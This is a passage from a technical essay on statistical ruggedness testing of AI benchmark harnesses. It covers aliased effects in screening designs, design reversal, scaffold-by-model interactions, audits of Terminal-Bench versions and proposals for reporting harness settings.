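| 2 | + | − | − | + | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | 63.5 | 73.5 |
| 7 | + | − | − | + | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| 8 | − | − | + | − | 63.5 | 73.5 |

The B × E column is the exact opposite of column D, temperature. In the first eight runs, the four with high temperature average 71.5 and the four with low temperature average 68.5, so temperature appears to add 3 points. Temperature actually has no effect, and the apparent gain is the B × E interaction of −3 with its sign reversed. This is called aliasing, or confounding, and it occurs when two effects can't be separated because their sign patterns are the same or exactly opposite.

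The statistical tests don't reveal the mistake. With the error estimated from four repeated runs, the critical effect was 2.9 points, so the evaluator would declare temperature's false 3-point effect significant. Dong's method would instead treat the false 3 points as noise. That would raise the critical effect from 2.3 to 4.1 points, and the real effect of the output-token limit (+4) would no longer count as significant. Aliasing can also hide an effect completely. If high temperature really lowered the score by 3 points, the real and false effects would cancel and temperature would appear to have no effect.

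Repeating the runs with every sign reversed separates the effect of temperature (D) from the interaction between B and E. When B and E both change sign, their product stays the same, but D changes. The runs with high temperature now average 68.5 and those with low temperature 71.5, so temperature appears to have an effect of −3 instead of +3. The average of these two estimates is 0, the true effect, and half the difference between them is 3, the size of the interaction. The effects of B and E are +6 and +4 in both sets of runs.

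Every column has this weakness. LCGC Europe's account of screening designs counts 15 interactions mixed into each main effect of the eight-run design, three of them between pairs of settings. The pairs are:

| Column | Pairs whose interactions it contains, with the sign reversed |
|---|---|
| A | BF, CD, EG |
| B | AF, CG, DE |
| C | AD, BG, EF |
| D | AC, BE, FG |
| E | AG, BD, CF |
| F | AB, CE, DG |
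| G | AE, BC, DF |

An evaluator who suspects a particular interaction can use this list before starting. If extraction is in column B, the output-token limit is in column E, and column D is left empty, column D measures their interaction, mixed with the interactions AC and FG. This leaves room for only six settings.

### The electrode that seemed too deep

Chemists have run into this problem. *pH measurements in rainwater* (National Bureau of Standards, 1986) reports experiments in which researchers varied seven conditions while measuring the acidity of dilute hydrochloric acid. One condition was the electrode's depth, either 1 or 3 cm below the surface. In the first eight runs, the shallower position appeared to raise the reading by 27 thousandths of a pH unit. When the researchers repeated the same eight runs on another day, the effect was 14 thousandths. When they switched every condition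 in each run to its other setting, it was −16 thousandths.

When the researchers combined all three sets, giving the reversed runs as much weight as the other two together, the effect of depth was only 2 thousandths. The interactions mixed into it came to −18 thousandths, which was statistically significant. If they had only repeated the original design, both sets would have shown a depth effect in the same direction, and they would have added an unnecessary rule about electrode depth to the procedure. This is why ASTM International prefers reversing a design to repeating it.

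Its standard uses data from these experiments as an example and suggests that the likely cause is an interaction between adding potassium chloride and adding sodium nitrate. Each changed the reading a great deal, and their interaction falls in the same column as depth. The standard's general rule is that settings interact only when each has a large effect of its own. This rule helps decide which explanation to check first, and in the invented example it would point to extraction and the output-token limit. But it isn't reliable enough to replace the extra runs, as a study of AI agents shows below.

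### What the remedies cost

Seven settings form 21 pairs, each of which may interact. Estimating those 21 interactions, the seven main effects and the overall average separately takes at least 29 runs. An evaluator who only wants main effects that pairwise interactions don't distort can use 16 runs.

| Plan for seven settings | Runs | Main effects | Pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-run design | 8 | Each contains three pairwise interactions | Not separable from main effects |
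| Twelve-run design | 12 | Each contains a third of many pairwise interactions | Not separable from main effects |
| Eight runs and their reversal | 16 | Free of pairwise interactions | Measured in groups of three |
| Full grid | 128 | Free of all interactions | All 21 measured separately |

The twelve-run design spreads an interaction between two settings across the other nine columns. An interaction of −3 points shifts the estimate in each of those columns by 1 point, up or down, but doesn't change the estimated effects of the two settings themselves. No single false effect is large, but the shifts also reach the unused columns, which are used to estimate noise, so the evaluator will overestimate it.

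Reversal takes as many runs as doing every run twice and gives the same precision, with a standard error of 0.5*s* for each effect. An evaluator can also see the first eight results before deciding whether to do the other eight runs. If the provider's service changes in between, the effects won't be biased as long as the change shifts all eight later scores equally, because each half is balanced. The sixteen runs can also test an eighth setting, kept at + in the first half and − in the second, but any change over time would then look like an effect of that setting. According to Vander Heyden and colleagues, testing more than eight settings with this protection takes at least 32 runs.

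Interactions among three settings still distort the main effects, although they are usually smaller than those between pairs. The design also measures pairwise interactions only in groups of three, so an interaction of 3 points in column D's group could come from extraction and the output-token limit, from one of the other two pairs, or from a mixture. The evaluator can settle this by running all four combinations of the suspected pair's levels with everything else fixed, repeating them as often as the noise requires.

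Maestroni, Vazquez and colleagues (2018), in *Ruggedness testing of an analytical method for pesticide residues in potato*, varied seven settings using a small design and then a richer one. The small design had eight runs, repeated three times for a total of 24. The richer one was a 34-run definitive screening design. They compared the two on statistical significance, cost and how much each revealed about the settings.

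The extra ten runs provide information that repeating the original eight would not. Repeating eight runs three times reduces the standard error from 0.71*s* to 0.41*s*, but it leaves the aliasing unchanged, so a false effect only becomes more convincing. A definitive screening design consists mainly of pairs of runs with opposite signs, which protect the main effects as a reversal does. It also tests numerical settings at a middle level, so it can reveal an effect that begins partway through the interval, as the effect of the memory limits did in Anthropic's experiment. The design suits quantities such as time and memory better than templates or extraction rules, which have no middle level.

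For most harnesses, the best default seems to be eight runs followed by eight more with every setting reversed. A full grid of 128 runs makes sense only if the benchmark takes very little compute to run, and an evaluator with enough compute for the full grid would usually learn more by testing other models.

### Do the parts of a real harness interact?

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* reports results for all eight combinations of its agent's three tools, which makes it possible to check the assumption on real data. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, had to translate 400 mathematical statements from textbooks and lecture notes into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and language-model judges found that it kept the meaning.

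| Specialised translator | Search tools | Faithful without compiler feedback | Faithful with compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Yes | No | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| No | Yes | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Yes | Yes | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Averaged over the other tools, compiler feedback added 32.3 points, the search tools 6.8 and the translator 0.9. The interaction was −5.6 points between feedback and search, −2.9 between feedback and the translator, and only −0.2 between search and the translator. The study reports the first two as −11.1 and −5.9 because it doesn't halve the difference between effects.

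The average effect of search therefore doesn't match its effect in any actual configuration. Search added 12.4 points when the agent had no compiler feedback and 1.2 points when it did. It raised the share of translations that compiled by 19.5 points without feedback and lowered it by 4.1 points with feedback. The overlap between the tools explains this well, since both rely on the same installation of Lean, and an agent that can read the compiler's error messages learns much of what it would otherwise have to look up.

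The translator is an exception to the rule that only settings with large effects interact. It raised the score by 3.9 points without feedback and lowered it by 2.0 with feedback, so its average effect was close to zero. An evaluator who dropped every setting with a small average effect would have missed this interaction.

Suppose the researchers had saved money by running only a balanced half of the eight combinations. One such half has the three runs with a single tool and the run with all three. The other has the run with no tools and the three runs with two. In either half, each tool's effect can't be separated from the interaction between the other two tools.

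| Tool | Full grid | One tool or all three | No tools or two tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | +32.3 | +32.1 | +32.5 |
| Search tools | +6.8 | +3.9 | +9.8 |
| Specialised translator | +0.9 | −4.6 | +6.5 |

Either half would have been enough to identify the most important tool and measure its effect accurately, but the two would have given conflicting results for the translator. In one half it would have looked harmful and worth removing, and in the other it would have ranked close to search. Both results lie outside the full study's 95 per cent interval for the translator, −2.1 to +4.0. Each half is the reversal of the other, so averaging the two gives the correct 0.9.

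This is a hard test for a small design because the study switched whole tools on and off, and one of them more than doubled the success rate. The starting point, with no tools, was also unusual because it used a single attempt by the model instead of an agent working in a loop, which may have made the interactions look larger. Ho and colleagues' additions to a coding agent all had small effects and showed no visible interactions. Both results fit what chemists expect, which is that interactions become noticeable when one change is very large. Evaluators who see an effect of 10 points or more in their first eight runs should probably assume that it interacts with something, and run the reversal.

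### The model as another setting

A setting can also interact with the thing being measured. When the National Bureau of Standards researchers added potassium chloride, the reading rose by about 85 thousandths of a pH unit in two hydrochloric acid solutions and by about 115 thousandths in two sulfuric acid solutions. The glass electrode broke towards the end, and the effects of both added salts were much smaller with a replacement of the same make and model. A ruggedness test on one solution with one electrode would have given precise figures that didn't apply to the others.

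In an AI evaluation, the model takes the place of the solution. If a setting changes every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and anyone can correct for the change. If it affects two models differently, the gap between their scores changes by the difference between the effects. The strict extraction rule in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study affected some models more than others.

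Sometimes a setting has a similar effect on different models. The Lean study also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no tools and with all three tools. The tools added 37 points for Claude and 37.5 for Gemini, compared with 40.75 for GPT-5.2. Testing any one of these models would have given an evaluator a good idea of the effect on the other two.

### Three models, three scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, from May 2026, argues that when models have similar abilities, the scaffold often affects the score on long tasks more than the choice of model does. To test this, the researchers ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination twice, with the same limits of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step.

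The minimal scaffold had no way to shorten the agent's record of its work and didn't retry after a failed tool call. The improved scaffold did both and described its tools more briefly. The full scaffold also made the agent check its work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The average percentages of tasks solved were:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
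|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The researchers calculated the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, which averaged 18.48, and the variance across models within each scaffold, which averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. They also compared each of the three pairs of models under each of the three pairs of scaffolds. In six of these nine comparisons, the model that did better under one scaffold did worse under the other. A different model came first with each scaffold.

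Averaged over the three models, the full scaffold scored 10 points higher than the minimal one, far more than chance could explain. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative, because the researchers' choices raised it. They chose three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, which kept the differences between models small, and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, which made the differences between scaffolds large. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere, and in Liu and Han's comparison of existing scaffolds, the choice of model mattered more.

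There is also too little data to say much about the models. Bjarnason and colleagues' typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points if two runs are averaged. With that much noise, three equally good models would show an average variance of about 3.7 within each scaffold, more than the observed 2.37. The denominator of the ratio could therefore be due entirely to chance.

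The reversals have the same problem. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts. Six is the most that a grid of this shape can produce, since a pair of models can't switch order between all three pairs of scaffolds. But even if the models were equally good and their order under each scaffold were random, all six reversals would appear 47 per cent of the time.

Another way to look for an interaction is to predict each score using only the model's average and the scaffold's average. The largest error is 2.3 points, and the errors overall are no bigger than noise would produce. So the grid is good evidence that a scaffold can move scores by 10 points, but almost none that the effect differs between models. The paper's recommendation that evaluators either use one stated scaffold for every model or vary the scaffold systematically is still sensible. But evaluators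 who vary the scaffold need many more than two runs for each combination, or more tasks.

### Do different scaffolds rank models the same way?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger analysis of these interactions. It covers about 30,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to divide the variation in scores among its sources, which include the model, the task, the scaffold and the interactions between them.

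They define inter-scaffold reliability as the agreement between two scaffolds that test the same models on the same tasks. It works like the agreement between two examiners marking the same students. In symbols,

inter-scaffold reliability = (*M* + *MT*/*n*) ÷ (*M* + *MT*/*n* + *MS* + *e*/*n*)

where *M* is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and tasks, *MT* is the interaction between model and task, *MS* is the interaction between model and scaffold, *e* is the remaining variation and *n* is the number of tasks. The result is near 1 when scaffolds put the models in the same order and near 0 when they don't. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't lower it.

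Among the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing scientific results. Model rankings would be similar across two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, but on Online-Mind2Web the ranking with one scaffold is little help in predicting the ranking with another.

These estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and not every model ran with every scaffold. The 95 per cent interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks very probably differ, but the exact figures could easily change with another scaffold or two. Reliability also depends on which models are tested, because nearly equal models are hard to rank under any conditions.

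More tasks would barely help. For a ranking based on *n* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the formula is

reliability of the model ranking = *M* ÷ (*M* + *MT*/*n* + *MS*/*s* + *e*/(*n* × *s*))

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by *n*. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes *M* ÷ (*M* + *MS*/*s*), and only more scaffolds can raise its value further. If *M* and *MS* are equal, its maximum is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues calculate that infinitely many tasks of the same sort would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

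The same data rank complete systems very reliably. When Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and scaffold as one competitor, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. A company choosing a finished agent can therefore trust the order of these leaderboards much more than a researcher can when trying to find the best model. Hardy and colleagues also found that, for rankings across many kinds of task, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using more benchmarks averages out the advantages a model has on one benchmark, but not any advantage it has with one scaffold.

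Across the nine benchmarks, there was about a 50 per cent chance that scores varied more between models than between scaffolds, so the results don't support the idea that scaffolds generally matter more. Scaffolds probably had more influence than models over which tasks an agent solved (84 per cent probability). Two scaffolds can therefore have similar overall scores while succeeding on different tasks.

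### Testing ruggedness on several models

A harness that is rugged for one model may not be rugged for another, so a developer who wants to compare models has to run the ruggedness test on several. Making the model one of the seven columns in the eight-run design would be a mistake. The design would then estimate how much better one model is than the other, which the evaluator doesn't need from this test, and would mix the interactions between the model and each setting into the estimates for the other columns.

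The evaluator should instead run the whole design on each model and compare the effects. In an eight-run design, the difference between two models' effects has a standard error of *s*. If *s* is 1.5 points, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. With the reversal, that detectable difference falls to about 3 points. Testing three models with 16 runs each takes 48 runs, far fewer than a full grid on one model.

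Each model should get the same runs. Giving one model the original eight and another the reversed eight would halve the number of runs, but a real interaction between two settings would look like a difference between the models. In the invented example, temperature would appear to raise the first model's score by 3 points and lower the second's by 3, although it affects neither.

Averaging a setting's effect over models can hide how much it matters for each one. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode did much worse than the other scaffolds with one model, but much better than one of those scaffolds with another model. An evaluator who reported only the average for each scaffold might conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. A report should give the effect for each model separately, along with the largest difference between any two of these effects.

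The models should also differ in ways that are likely to matter. A sensible minimum of three might include a leading reasoning model, a small model that often ignores the required format, and one that writes very long responses, preferably from different developers. If a setting causes trouble for one model in ten, three models chosen at random will include no affected model 73 per cent of the time, and it takes 22 models to have a 90 per cent chance of including one. Choosing models that are likely to be affected improves those odds considerably.

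## Which settings must be fixed, and which must be reported?

A ruggedness test gives an evaluator an estimated effect and a confidence interval for each setting, which the evaluator must then turn into instructions for other teams. The right instruction for a setting depends on how its interval compares with the margin (the largest effect that would not matter in practice) and on whether the setting is part of the claim that people will make with the score.

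| Result of the test | Is the setting part of the claim? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely inside the margin | Yes or no | Let it vary within the tested range, and record it |
| Effect larger than the margin | No | Fix it, or average over several levels |
| Effect larger than the margin | Yes | State it as a condition of the score |
| Interval crosses the edge of the margin | Yes or no | Treat it as important until more runs settle the question |

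In the invented eight-run example, with a margin of 2 points and every run done twice, only temperature falls in the first row, so the written procedure can leave it open between the two levels tested. Lenient extraction adds 6 points. The procedure should prescribe an extraction rule, because people who cite the score don't mean the agent's ability to follow an answer format. The higher output-token limit adds 4 points. The developer can either state the limit with the score ("72 per cent with at most 32,000 tokens") or set it so high that it hardly ever cuts off a response. The intervals of the other four settings cross the edge of the margin. It makes sense to fix all four for now, since following a prescribed tool timeout or template takes other teams almost no effort.

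Fixing a setting works best when it has a right answer. For example, an evaluator can compare extraction rules with a human reading of the same responses and prescribe the most accurate rule. No prompt template is correct in that sense, and the one a developer prescribes may suit some models better than others. Averaging over several templates reduces this risk and doesn't have to take more runs. For example, the developer can randomly assign one of four templates to each question, publish the assignment and use it for every model.

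Settings with no important effect still belong in the record, because the test covered only certain models and they may affect a later model's score. The harness can write all its settings to a file automatically, so recording them takes little effort.

### How tightly to control a quantity

When a numerical setting matters, other teams need to know how far they can depart from the nominal value. Vander Heyden and colleagues give a formula for the interval within which a setting has no significant effect:

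limits = nominal ± (high level − low level) × critical effect ÷ (2 × size of the effect)

The formula narrows the tested range until the effect across it equals the critical effect. It assumes that the result changes linearly between the two levels, so halving the distance between them halves the effect.

In their example, the pH of a solution affects how well an instrument separates two substances. The nominal pH was 6.8 and the tested levels were 6.5 and 7.1. The effect was 0.427 and the critical effect was 0.370, so the limits are

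6.8 ± 0.6 × 0.370 ÷ (2 × 0.427) = 6.8 ± 0.26, or 6.54 to 7.06

In practice, a laboratory would keep the pH between 6.6 and 7.0.

This example uses the critical effect for the 10 per cent level. At the usual 5 per cent level the critical effect is 0.500, so the effect of pH is not significant and needs no interval. The width of the interval therefore depends on the error rate the analyst chose. It also depends on the noise, because a noisier test has a larger critical effect and so a wider "safe" interval. An evaluator can avoid both problems by replacing the critical effect with the margin, and the estimated effect with the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose a step limit of 100, tested at 80 and 120, has an effect of 4 points with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2. With a margin of 2 points, the limits are 100 ± 40 × 2 ÷ (2 × 5.2), or about 92 to 108 steps.

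The straight-line assumption is reasonable for a small change in pH, but it fails for timeouts, because once a command has enough time to finish, any further time makes no difference. Suppose a benchmark has a nominal tool timeout of 60 seconds, and 4 per cent of its tasks depend on a command that takes 55 seconds. If an evaluator tests limits of 40 and 80 seconds, the effect is 4 points, and with a margin of 2 the formula gives a safe interval of 50 to 70 seconds. But a limit of 50 seconds, which is inside that interval, lowers the score by the full 4 points, while a limit of 80, which is outside it, does not lower the score at all. Token, memory and step limits can all behave like this, as memory did in Anthropic's experiment.

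For such settings, a minimum is more useful than an interval, and finding it requires testing intermediate levels. Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0. They normally raised any time, memory or processor limit that was too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading code needed. In the example above, this would give a timeout of about 83 seconds. The rule is easy to check, but it leaves enough room only for solutions that need about as much as the reference solution does. They chose not to tune the limits further, partly because a limit also affects how difficult a task is. A time limit can therefore be part of the claim, since repairing a program within an hour is a different ability from repairing it with no time limit.

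### Checks before each use

A ruggedness test shows that a procedure works within certain limits, but not that it is working today. Chemists use system suitability checks for that, and Vander Heyden and colleagues use the ruggedness test to set the limits for those checks. Limits based only on an analyst's experience tend to be too strict, so other laboratories fail them for no good reason. Setting the limit at the worst value where the method still gives an answer would be too lax, because equipment could pass while operating far from any conditions that had been tested.

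Their solution is to find the worst result that permitted conditions can produce. In the worked example, five settings affected how well the instrument separated two substances. The analysts set all five to their less favourable levels, kept the other settings at their nominal levels and repeated the run three times. The separation averaged 4.80, compared with 5.81 over the whole test. The lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the 4.80 average, 4.65, became the limit for routine use. They recommend setting such limits only for a method whose main result has already proved robust, so that a reading near the limit indicates unfavourable conditions but not a wrong answer.

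AI evaluators already do parts of this. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, every new or changed task goes through simple tests in which the reference solution must earn full marks and an agent that does nothing must earn none. Rerunning the reference solution before each use would also be worthwhile, because in 12 of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, an external dependency such as a software package or a website had changed after the benchmark's release. The rule in *CAVEWOMAN* against reporting gains where software could extract less than 95 per cent of the answers is a similar check.

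The checks below are proposals for a fuller set. For all but the first two, the developer needs to work out a limit from the ruggedness test.

| Proposed check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| Reference solutions pass, and an agent that does nothing fails | Repair the task or its environment |
| Each changed setting reached the model | Change the provider or correct the request |
| Share of unreadable answers, for each model | Read a sample by hand and correct the extraction rule |
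| Share of attempts that ran out of time | Check the machines and the provider's speed |
| Share of outputs cut off by the token limit | Look for a lower limit at the provider |
| Share of failed calls after retries | Repeat the affected tasks |
| Score of a stored open model on a small fixed set of tasks | Look for a change in the harness |

For instance, a developer could set a limit on unreadable answers by combining the permitted settings that produce the most of them and doing three runs. If 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of the answers were unreadable, the chemists' calculation would give a limit of 1.2 + 2.92 × 0.2 ÷ √3, or 1.5 per cent. That limit is for an average. Single runs vary more, so a check on one run should allow about 1.9 per cent.

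A failed check is a reason to investigate the result before publishing, not to discard it, because a low score may be real. Some models, for example, repeat themselves until they reach the token limit on any provider. The stored open model in the last row works like a chemist's reference standard. Its weights never change, so an unusual score must come from chance or from the software around it.

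### What the score is for

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the scores compare the models under that harness. If each ran in an agent built around it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the lead may have nothing to do with the model. Zhu and colleagues liken this to motor racing, where a test bench compares engines but a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't show that the engine is better.

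An evaluator therefore has to decide what to compare before deciding what to fix. This table suggests how four kinds of setting could be handled for four common claims:

| Setting | One model's score | The order of models | A deployed system's performance | The most a model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Most accurate rule | Same accurate rule for all | The product's own rule | Most accurate rule |
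| Prompt template | Prescribed, or averaged over several | Same for all, or averaged over several | The product's own | Best found for that model |
| Scaffold | Stated with the score | Same for all, or several | The product's own | Best found for that model |
| Time and token limits | Stated with the score | High enough that models rarely reach them | The product's own | As generous as a determined user could afford |

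An equal shift in every model's score matters for the first claim but not for the second. The right extraction rule can also depend on the claim. If a company's software accepts answers only in a fixed format, an answer in any other format is a failure for that company, and the strict rule correctly scores it as one. The right kind of web access depends on the claim too. BrowseComp is a set of questions that agents answer by searching the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed or matched conditions like these for comparing models, because search results change from day to day. But a company that sells a search agent needs to know how well the agent works on the live web.

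### The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit

The repair of Terminal-Bench shows how much the choice of which settings to fix and which to report can depend on the claim. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to gather bug reports and records of past runs, check each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and propose repairs. Human maintainers reviewed the proposals, and version 2.1 included repairs to 28 tasks. In 57 per cent of the repaired tasks, the instructions and the grading code disagreed. For example, one task's grading code required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Outside changes affected 43 per cent of the repaired tasks, and inadequate resources or other faults in the environment affected 29 per cent. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

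Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12.1 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40 per cent, lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from them, and some repairs removed credit for solutions that should not have passed. Five tasks went from pass rates of 15 per cent or less to more than 50 per cent and account for about 63 per cent of the total change on the repaired tasks.

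The rankings under the two versions had a correlation of 0.958 (95 per cent interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean identical order. With 19 agents, that correlation corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.6 places, and no agent moved more than three. Rankings would shift somewhat in any repeat of the test, even without repairs.

So the faults in version 2.0 hardly affected readers who wanted to tell strong agents from weak ones. They badly misled anyone who took the score as an estimate of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, and they could mislead someone choosing between agents ranked close together on the leaderboard. The correlation is also high partly because the agents ranged widely in ability. Among 19 agents of nearly equal ability, the same repairs would have changed the order much more.

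### One harness for every model

For ranking models, the simplest policy is to run all of them in one published harness. This needs only one set of runs per model and prevents differences between harnesses from being mistaken for differences between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent with a standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with that harness and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. Mixing harnesses on a leaderboard could therefore change one model's score by about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

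The main objection to a common harness is that no harness is neutral. Developers often tune a model to work with their own scaffold, and a common harness favours whichever model suits it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a scaffold that its makers had tuned around one model and that gave a lower score with another. Tuning doesn't explain every gap between scaffolds, since longer time limits closed most of GPT 5.4's gap on Terminal-Bench. Zhu and colleagues reply that the harness need not be neutral as long as evaluators publish it and claim only that one model did better under it. This is correct, but it doesn't help the many leaderboard readers who want to know which model is better in general.

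It is also hard to give every model exactly the same harness. Zhu and colleagues point out that providers accept tool descriptions in different forms. One of OpenAI's modes requires the description to mark every input as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of a common standard, so one tool may need two descriptions. Microsoft's Azure service can block a request before it reaches the model, and a harness that checks only answers would count this as the model's failure. To deal with both problems, the evaluator can publish the rules for translating tool descriptions and count blocked requests separately.

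### Several harnesses, with the spread

Running each model in several harnesses shows whether a conclusion survives a change of harness, which a single fixed harness can never do. The minimum that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends is two models in two harnesses, with the tasks, grading and stopping rules held constant. Alongside the scores, it wants evaluators to report how much scores vary between harnesses and between models, how many pairs of models change order, and the size of the interaction between model and harness. It measures the interaction with partial eta squared:

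partial eta squared = interaction variation ÷ (interaction variation + unexplained variation)

The variation here is a sum of squared deviations. A value near 0 means that the harnesses affect all the models alike, apart from noise. The measure tends to be too high in small grids, so the paper recommends reporting it with an uncertainty interval or a corrected version.

The spread depends on which harnesses the evaluator picks, and evaluators have no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are. If the evaluator reports only the lowest and highest scores, one of the formats Zhu and colleagues suggest, the gap also tends to grow with the number of harnesses. For example, if the standard deviation between harnesses is 4 points, the gap will average about 4.5 points with two harnesses and 9.3 with five. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is the better figure to publish,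 together with the list of harnesses.

The number of attempts is the more practical obstacle. Ten models on 500 tasks need 5,000 attempts with one harness and 15,000 with three. Using one harness for the full benchmark and a second for 100 of the tasks would add only 1,000 attempts. With the noise typical of coding agents, this would reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or larger in a single model's score. That is still enough to identify a model badly matched to the main harness.

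### The best harness for each model

The third policy is to search for the prompt, scaffold and limits that bring out each model's best performance. This avoids penalising a model for a harness that doesn't suit it. The policy also suits safety testing, where underestimating a model's abilities is the dangerous error. A low score in an unsuitable harness doesn't rule out that the model could help someone carry out an attack, because the attacker could use a better harness.

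In 2024, evaluators of dangerous abilities worked out a procedure for such a search. They planned to improve the prompt and scaffold on one set of tasks and then measure the score on another. Failures with an easy, general remedy, such as a crash or a refusal, would not count against the model, but failures with no obvious remedy would. The procedure was based on experience and judgement, and nobody had yet carried it out in full. In its current guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that too little effort hides abilities a model has, while too much tuning to the test can exaggerate them. The network wants evaluators to document each round of changes, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

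If the final score comes from the same tasks used to choose the harness, this policy rewards luck. Suppose an evaluator tries several equally good harnesses, and repeat runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the best of two runs will be 0.8 points too high, the best of five 1.7 points and the best of ten 2.3 points. A company that tries ten harnesses on its own model and two on a rival's therefore gains about 1.5 points from chance alone. It could also pick the harness that makes its model look best against the rival. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* concedes that disclosure alone may not prevent this.

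The remedy is to search for each model's best harness on one set of tasks, with the same budget for every model, and then measure the final score on fresh tasks. This search takes a lot of compute. Even a fair search only shows that a model can do at least this well, because someone might later find a better harness.

The choice among the three policies should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A public ranking of models should use one fixed harness, with a second as a check. A test for dangerous abilities needs the best harness the evaluator can find. A company choosing an agent should test the complete products it might buy, each in the harness it comes with. Zhu and colleagues recommend separate leaderboards for models and for complete systems. ARC Prize now does something similar by publishing two labelled scores.

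### Reporting the harness

Under all three policies, readers need to know which harness produced a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a Harness Card, a structured description that would accompany every agent score. It has seven parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, how it is isolated, and its step and task limits |
| Tool | The tools, their descriptions and the form of error messages |
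| Context | The context limit, how the scaffold shortens or retrieves old material, and lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's control loop and the rules for retries |
| Observability | The logs and records the harness keeps |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's output, including its own checks |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects and points where a person must approve |

The card is meant to make a harness visible without requiring everyone to use the same one. It mainly covers the agent's side, so evaluators should combine it with the minimum list from Zhu and colleagues. That list includes the versions of the benchmark and the grader, the rules for scoring and combining results, the uncertainty of the score, and what the evaluation compared.

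Current practice falls far short of either list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked them for a few basic settings, mainly the temperature, the prompt template, the output-token limit, the reasoning setting and top-p, a second control on randomness. At least one was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside reports contained 16.6 per cent of the fields and the developers' reports contained none.

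These figures probably overstate the secrecy somewhat. The analysis relies on shared databases, which may lack settings that a developer described in a long technical report. It also counts a result as incomplete if just one field is missing. Even so, a reader comparing two scores usually can't find out whether the settings matched. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

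Longer forms are unlikely to solve this. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists filled in by hand take a lot of effort and have never been widely adopted. A ruggedness test could help by identifying the few settings that readers need to see next to the score. The rest can stay in the file the harness writes automatically.

### When the benchmark itself changes

A benchmark's version is one of the conditions of a score, as the 2.1 audit shows. Terminal-Bench now gives each version three numbers, in the style of software releases. The number that changes tells users what to do with old results:

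| Number that changes | Typical change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits | Rerun the agents |
| Second | A corrected or stricter grader | Regrade the saved work |
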